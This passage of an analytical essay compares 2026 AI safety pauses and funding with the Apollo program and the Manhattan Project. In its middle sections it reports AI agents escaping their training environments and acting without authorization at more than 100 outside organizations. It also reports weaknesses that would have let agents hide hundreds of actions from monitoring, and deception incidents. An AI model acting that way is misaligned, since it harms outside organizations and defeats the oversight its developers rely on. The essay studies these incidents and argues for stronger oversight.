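| Anthropic, from November 2026 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, at least six weeks | No matching pause announced |

The biggest difference is who had the authority to stop. The Saturn rockets alone involved more than 250 subcontractors, according to *The Program Management Concept*, and NASA was the customer for all of their work. When NASA suspended crewed flights, no contractor could carry on and win the business. OpenAI could stop only its own work. Google and Meta also disclosed that their models had entered other companies' systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, but they did not have to stop when OpenAI did. If the companies agreed to stop together, they could face an antitrust case, and Trump said in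 September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes."

NASA also had less to lose from stopping than an AI company does, because Congress paid for the delay. An AI company must cover that cost itself and may also lose customers. OpenAI says its new security standards have caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

NASA could be patient for most of its pause because its only rival was also grounded. In April 1967, newspapers warned that the Soviet Union might use the American pause to get ahead. Vladimir Komarov died that same month when his Soyuz spacecraft crashed, and the Soviets didn't fly another crew until October 1968. When the Soviets seemed close to sending people around the Moon, NASA moved Apollo 8 forward. AI firms are under that kind of pressure from rivals nearly all the time.

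The astronauts' deaths made a stop almost unavoidable. No deaths are known from the AI incidents, so the companies have faced less public pressure to stop for long. They also have a harder technical problem. NASA never identified the spark for certain, but it could remove the material that had burned, which made any later spark less dangerous. OpenAI can close the routes its agents used to get out, and it set teams of agents to look for more. Like the fire in the copied cabin, these tests were useful, and they exposed several unknown flaws. But closing a route does not stop a model from looking for another, and nobody can remove that tendency as simply as NASA removed flammable material.

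### Anthropic's delay without an accident

Anthropic postponed pretraining from November to January, mainly to protect its model weights better and to improve alignment, which means making a model's behavior match what people intend. No accident prompted this latest delay. In that respect Anthropic did better than NASA, which had the Phillips review in 1965 but stopped only after the fire.

Amodei still calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he considers a six-week pause a serious sacrifice in a race where leading American firms are rarely more than a few months apart. Dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than 100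 other employees are following. But smaller experiments continue and will make up some of the lost time, according to *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026).

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes this as a first step toward a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors. Amodei wants a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). If a company trained a new frontier model every four months, a 14-day wait would keep its newest model out of that research for about an eighth of the time, and a 60- to 90-day wait would do so for half to three-quarters of the time.

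Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because only the company knew the original date and will decide when it is ready. Anthropic also released new models ten days before its shares began trading in November. The blog admits that the prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and that a false statement there would carry legal risk. So the delay is probably real, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is long enough.

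Other critics think it is far too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than America's lead over China. He wants American firms to pause as soon as possible while the government tries to negotiate a slowdown with Beijing. If he is right about the time needed, no single company's pause could be enough. His plan depends on China agreeing, and he accepts that if China refused, development would have to resume, as slowly as possible.

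### Who investigates an AI accident

Outsiders have examined some of the AI incidents. In August, METR published a short investigation of the July attack. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its main safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. The Apollo board was less independent, because most of its members were NASA employees, but it had the burned spacecraft, 21 panels of specialists and the means to rebuild the cabin. Outside AI investigators depend much more on what a company lets them see.

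Companies have also chosen when to tell the public. On September 16 OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected behavior by its models and introduced a new way to report safety problems inside the company (Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). It had found some of these cases almost four months earlier, on May 25, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. OpenAI now promises to publish such reports even before it has fully solved the problem. Google disclosed its May incidents in September, after a newspaper asked about them. NASA kept the Phillips review from Congress for longer than either company waited, but it had a duty to keep Congress informed, and senators could question Webb about it in public.

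Outsiders need this information more with AI than they did with Apollo. A faulty spacecraft most endangered its crew, who had volunteered, understood much of the risk and gained a say in the redesign. The organizations that OpenAI's agents reached had not agreed to take part in a test. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity linked to its agents. Some of these organizations may have suffered no harm, but none had a say in whether training should resume.

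Gibbons lists safety practice as one of three parts of the nuclear comparison that writers have neglected. She worries about malicious use of released models, but some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during training and testing, with no malicious user involved. Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would come too late to prevent incidents like these.

OpenAI has started to borrow safety practices from the nuclear and aviation industries. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to prepare structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would amount to a "safety case," an organized argument, with evidence, that the risks are acceptable. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make safety cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because more capable models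 behave in new ways. NASA's reasoning about ignition also shows how a safety case can go wrong. That reasoning was clear and logical, but it relied on a false belief, and nobody with the power to stop the test challenged it.

American nuclear power stations have on-site government inspectors, and the regulator can order a reactor to shut down. Anthropic's arrangement with METR, which became its outside evaluator in October, is a partial equivalent. Amodei wants the law to require such evaluators and tests, and to let a regulator block the release of a dangerous model. To deal with accidents like those of 2026, the regulator would also need the power to stop a training run, and its investigators would need a legal right to the records. Otherwise, a company could resume training just by saying it had fixed the problem.

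## NASA after the Moon landings and the missing finish line

Congress funded the long pause in crewed flights after the Apollo 1 fire, but it was already cutting NASA's budget each year, and the cuts continued after the first Moon landing. For anyone who wants an Apollo program for AGI, it matters why the original lost funding while it was succeeding and whether the same could happen to AI.

### A budget that fell before the landing

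The figures below come from The Planetary Society's *Historical NASA Budget Dataset*, which adjusts for inflation with an index NASA designed for aerospace projects. The dataset's unadjusted budgets are within $4 million of those in the official *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*.

| Fiscal year | Budget, $ billions of the time | Budget, billions of 2025 dollars | Share of federal spending |
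|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 0.96 | 14.9 | 0.76% |
| 1962 | 1.83 | 27.1 | 1.18% |
| 1963 | 3.67 | 52.8 | 2.29% |
| 1964 | 5.10 | 70.1 | 3.52% |
| 1965 | 5.25 | 69.8 | 4.31% |
| 1966 | 5.18 | 64.9 | 4.41% |
| 1967 | 4.97 | 59.4 | 3.45% |
| 1968 | 4.59 | 52.0 | 2.65% |
| 1969 | 4.00 | 42.9 | 2.31% |
| 1970 | 3.75 | 37.6 | 1.92% |
| 1971 | 3.31 | 31.3 | 1.61% |
| 1972 | 3.31 | 29.6 | 1.48% |
| 1973 | 3.41 | 28.8 | 1.35% |
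| 1974 | 3.04 | 24.0 | 1.21% |
| 1975 | 3.23 | 23.0 | 0.98% |

In constant dollars, NASA's budget peaked in fiscal 1964, five years before the Moon landing. It was 39 percent lower by fiscal 1969, which ended on June 30, about three weeks before Armstrong stepped onto the Moon. About $27 billion of the $47 billion drop in annual funding between fiscal 1964 and 1975 came before the landing.

NASA's share of federal spending peaked later, in 1966, because this measure counts money when NASA spent it rather than when Congress approved it. NASA's *55 Years Ago* also dates the peak to 1966 and explains that President Johnson lost interest in later space projects as the Vietnam War and domestic programs competed for money.

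Some of the early decline in NASA's budget was natural. NASA had to hire engineers and build launch sites and test stands before it could fly anyone. According to *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026), the early surge of money let NASA tackle all these problems at once. Its own staff grew from roughly 10,000 in 1960 to nearly 35,000 in 1964. Once this work was done, Apollo needed less money, and the budget could have stayed high only if a new project had taken its place. *Lessons from the Past* (Logsdon, 2014) records that Johnson refused to approve any of NASA's proposals for one between 1966 and 1968.

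### Rockets, missions and jobs

NASA had ordered 15 Saturn V rockets, with an option to buy more. On August 1, 1968, before any Apollo crew had flown, James Webb refused to pay for the slowest-to-make parts for additional rockets, a decision NASA describes as essentially shutting down the assembly line.

For a few years, the government could still have reversed Webb's decision. Zhang and Song (2025), in *The Rise and Fall of the Apollo Program and Its Enlightenment*, explain that the fiscal 1971 budget suspended production indefinitely, and that in 1972 officials decided not to keep the industrial capacity needed to restart it. Boeing, North American, Douglas and IBM switched their production lines to other equipment, most of the smaller suppliers left the business, and two of the 15 rockets never flew.

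NASA had planned ten landings, Apollo 11 through Apollo 20. It canceled Apollo 20 on January 4, 1970, because it needed the rocket to launch the Skylab space station and could not order another. That September, it canceled two more missions because of budget cuts. In 1971 Nixon considered canceling the last two, Apollo 16 and 17, but he let them fly.

Estimates of the job losses differ because they count different groups of workers. *American Space Programme Diminishes*, a newspaper report from April 1968, put total space employment at 420,000 in 1966 and fewer than 300,000 two years later, with 4,000 more jobs disappearing each month. More than a quarter of the jobs had gone before an Apollo spacecraft carried anyone into space. *Moonport* counts only Apollo jobs, which fell from 300,000 to 153,000 in 18 months. At the launch site in Florida, employment peaked at 26,000 in 1968, when the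 space program provided over 40 percent of the jobs in the surrounding county. Wernher von Braun warned that the country was "dismantling the high competence" of his rocket team.

### The plan to reach Mars

In February 1969 Nixon set up a Space Task Group under Vice President Spiro Agnew to plan what should follow Apollo. On August 4, two weeks after the landing, NASA showed the group a plan for a crew to leave for Mars on November 12, 1981, and arrive the following August. The group gave Nixon three options in September:

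- Option I would more than double NASA's budget by 1980. It included a Mars landing in the 1980s, a base on the Moon, a space station in lunar orbit and a 50-person station in Earth orbit.
- Option II would hold the budget steady for a few years and then raise it gradually, to build a space station and a vehicle to supply it. The Mars mission would wait until about 1986.
- Option III was almost the same as Option II, but set no date for Mars.

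Agnew and Thomas Paine, who had replaced Webb at NASA, both recommended Option II. Nixon chose none of the three options. In January 1970 he told Paine that "the mood of the people was for cuts in space."

Nixon (1970) gave his public answer on March 7 in *Statement About the Future of the United States Space Program*. He said space should become "a normal and regular part of our national life" and compete for money with everything else the government did. He still promised that Americans would eventually go to Mars, but gave no date and ruled out another crash program.

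In January 1972 Nixon approved the space shuttle, the only part of the Task Group's plan to survive. George Low, who had proposed the Apollo 8 flight, had argued that a shuttle would keep astronauts flying without committing the country to a new goal. A panel of scientific advisers had warned in October 1971 that the shuttle would need the kind of long-term commitment that had sustained Apollo, and saw no sign of it. In a comparison by the historian Walter McDougall, which Logsdon quotes, NASA had a destination for Apollo and built whatever would get there, but with the shuttle it built a vehicle and went wherever the vehicle could go, which turned out to be low Earth orbit.

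### Why the support ended

Logsdon argues that the government built Apollo to beat the Soviet Union and had little reason to keep paying for it after winning. After the second landing, Nixon said he "did not see the need to go to the moon six more times." He expected further flights to bring little benefit in foreign policy or American politics.

How Kennedy chose the goal supports this explanation. According to The New Atlantis, he and Johnson asked von Braun which of several space projects offered the best chance of beating the Soviets. Von Braun replied that the United States had only a "sporting chance" of sending a crew around the Moon first, but an excellent chance of landing one first.

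Opinion polls support Logsdon too. Zhang and Song cite a May 1961 Gallup poll in which 58 percent of Americans opposed paying for a Moon landing, and a 1973 survey in which 61 percent thought the country spent too much on space. The questions were different, but the public was reluctant both times. Kennedy overrode that reluctance because he thought the Cold War required it. By 1970 the Soviet Moon rocket had failed repeatedly, and Nixon had no similar reason to override it. Logsdon's account explains less well why the budget fell before 1969, when the race was still on. The end of construction and the cost of the Vietnam War probably explain more of that earlier decline.

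Nixon's defenders think he was right to return to normal spending. The Nixon Foundation (2015), which exists to promote his reputation, argues that Apollo cost more than the "rational means of the American economy" could bear. This claim goes too far, since the country did pay for Apollo, and NASA's whole budget never exceeded about 0.8 percent of GDP. A better argument is that more flights were not worth the money. Logsdon himself accepts that Nixon may have read the public's wishes correctly, and later budgets suggest that he did. In real terms, NASA's 1975 budget was still 54 percent higher than in 1961, and its 2026 budget of about $24 billion is close to the 1975 level, so Congress has been content with roughly that amount for half a century.

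The more persuasive criticism is about planning. Nixon cut NASA's budget without getting the agency to scale back its ambitions. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the shuttle *Columbia*, whose members included Logsdon, found an agency "straining to do too much with too little." The country also abandoned the Saturn V, a rocket that could reach the Moon. Dreier projects that Artemis, the current program to return there, will have spent about $105 billion by its first landing, planned for 2028. The New Atlantis argues, however, that the Saturn V was a poor basis for later spaceflight, because NASA had designed it in a hurry and every flight used up a whole rocket.

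### The bomb plants after the war

The Manhattan Project also lost its purpose when it succeeded. It spent an average of $18 million a month in the first half of 1946, down from $61 million a year earlier. More than 10,000 people left at the end of the war, including many of the operators at Oak Ridge. Monthly turnover among Oak Ridge's construction workers reached about 42 percent in November 1945, and the project's workforce kept shrinking until late 1946. Wellerstein blames uncertainty about the project's future and the slowness of Congress.

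The plants were deteriorating too. Radiation was making the graphite in Hanford's reactors swell, and in March 1946 operators shut down the oldest reactor to keep it in reserve. According to official figures published decades later, the United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and 13 a year later.

The Cold War ended the drift. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948 and tested its own bomb in 1949, and the Korean War began in 1950. Hanford restarted its oldest reactor in 1948, and by 1950 the US stockpile was more than twenty times its 1947 size. In 1950 DuPont also returned to atomic weapons work, agreeing to build a large plant at Savannah River in South Carolina, again for a fee of one dollar.

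Apollo had no such revival because the Soviets had dropped out of the race, and landing again could not beat them a second time. The bomb's makers had a rival that was catching up, and military planners could always find a use for more bombs. AI developers are closer to the bomb's makers, because their competitors are rarely far behind and customers keep finding uses for better models and more computing.

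### Models without a last launch

AI development has no equivalent of the last Apollo flight. A company releases a model, watches how people use it, corrects its faults and replaces it, often within months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Claude Fable 5 in June and Claude Opus 5 in July. Fable 5.1 followed on September 1, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here* (2026), and Opus 5.5 on September 22, according to Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Fable 5.2 came out in November.

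A company's series of models continues even when it cancels a release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, and by November ARC Prize had listed results for GPT-6.2. Anthropic's pretraining delay is also a pause between models. People disagree about which model, if any, was the first AGI, but companies can start on the next model without settling that question.

Customers pay for much of this work. The companies usually report annualized revenue, which is what they would take in over a full year at the rate of a recent month or quarter.

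| Company | Date | Annualized revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $6 billion | OpenAI's finance chief |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Over $20 billion | OpenAI's finance chief |
| OpenAI | August 2026 | Over $40 billion | Press report |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Nearly $70 billion | Unnamed sources; unconfirmed |
| Anthropic | End of July 2026 | Over $65 billion | One unnamed source; unconfirmed |

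The first two figures are from Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026), the third from The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026), and the fourth from Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026). A rise from just over $40 billion to nearly $70 billion in about seven weeks would be extraordinary, so the third and fourth figures may measure different things. The Anthropic figure is from Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026).

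If the two unconfirmed figures are right, customers are paying these companies about $135 billion a year, nearly twice NASA's largest budget in 2025 dollars. That is revenue rather than profit, and investors still supply much of the money. Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) says OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in new investment. One president and one Congress could end Apollo by approving less money. Nobody has that power over AI, although the large technology companies that build most of the data centers come closest.

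Zhang and Song think programs driven only by politics cannot last, and name AI as a field where governments should bring in private companies. They cite SpaceX's reusable rockets as an example of what the market can add. AI already has the market support they recommend, but the public has no way to decide that it has had enough.

### How a state project would end

A government that set up its own AGI project would have to decide when to stop. It could set a date instead of a goal, for example by funding the project for five years at a time and requiring Congress to vote on each renewal. This would give legislators a regular chance to end the project, but would also tempt its managers to exaggerate their progress before each vote.

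Projects can also last too long. The New Atlantis points out that Johnson used the space program to bring industry to the South, with large centers in Texas, Alabama and Florida and an engine-testing site in Mississippi. After Apollo, it argues, members of Congress defended these centers more for their jobs than for their contributions to spaceflight. An AGI project with data centers in a dozen states could become just as hard to close.

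Someone would also have to look after the systems. NASA could put an unused Saturn V in a museum, but a government that stopped work on a powerful model would still have to guard the weights, because a thief could run them. If it kept using the model, it would need staff to watch for misuse, fix newly discovered weaknesses and replace worn-out chips. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran its plants for decades, is therefore a better guide to this part of the work than Apollo. The government could instead hand the model back to a company, but the company would want to sell it, which might defeat the purpose of building it under state control.

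An AGI project would resemble the space shuttle in producing a general capability before anyone had agreed what to use it for. Logsdon calls the shuttle and the later space station expensive "mortgages" on NASA's budget, because running them left little money for exploration. A state AI project could likewise use most of its computing power to run the models it already had, leaving little for safety research or better models. Commercial developers face the same choice, but they can use the revenue from customers to buy more chips.

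Private funding could still collapse. Investors have paid for data centers expecting sales to keep growing quickly. If sales merely leveled off, companies would cut chip orders, and firms that had borrowed to build might fail. Unlike Apollo, which lost its funding after doing what it had promised, AI would lose funding because it had earned less than promised. The data centers would survive a crash, and a government or a richer company could buy them cheaply, but specialized suppliers might, like the makers of Saturn V parts, move on rather than wait for orders to recover.

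Declaring victory mainly endangers work that depends on public money. If OpenAI announced that it had reached AGI, its customers would keep paying for whatever they found useful. But a Congress that had funded a race to AGI might decide that the race was over. It would then be most likely to cut work that customers do not pay for, such as independent testing, research into controlling AI systems and protection against foreign spies. All of these would probably be needed more after AGI arrived than before.

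### Automated research as a decisive event

Some people think AI does have a finish line, the first system that can do AI research without human help. Such a system could design a better successor, which could design a better one still, and the first developer to reach this point might get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a version that outsiders could in principle recognize, in which an AI system builds its own successor with no human involvement. He put the chance of this at about 30 percent by 2027 and roughly 60 percent by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026).

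Simple arithmetic shows why the change might be sudden. Suppose AI does a share s of the research and takes almost no time over it, while people do the rest at their usual speed. Research then speeds up by a factor of:

1 / (1 − s)

If AI does 26 percent of the work, research goes about 1.35 times as fast. At 90 percent it goes 10 times as fast, and at 99 percent it goes 100 times as fast, so nearly all of the acceleration comes from automating the last part of the work. But experiments also take computing time, which software cannot simply remove. If waiting for experiments takes up a fifth of a project and cannot be shortened, the project can go at most five times as fast.

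The companies report rapid progress. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervised Claude's work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern," a system able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

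An independent test was less encouraging. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to settle the matter, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. Still, the test suggests that judging what is worth trying, and whether a result is sound, is harder to automate than writing the code.

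Overall progress has not visibly sped up either. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, has risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024. This is only weak evidence against a sudden change, because the formula predicts little acceleration at present levels of automation. A clear rise in that rate, or a company developing a model with almost no human work, would be much stronger evidence for a sudden change.

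Even if automated research settled which country or company led in AI, the work would not be finished. The United States went on to build thousands of bombs even after the Trinity test, which was also decisive. A system that could improve itself would need closer supervision than any earlier system, for as long as anyone ran it. A state project that treated the arrival of such a system as an endpoint, like the Moon landing, would be planning to cut staff when it needed them most.
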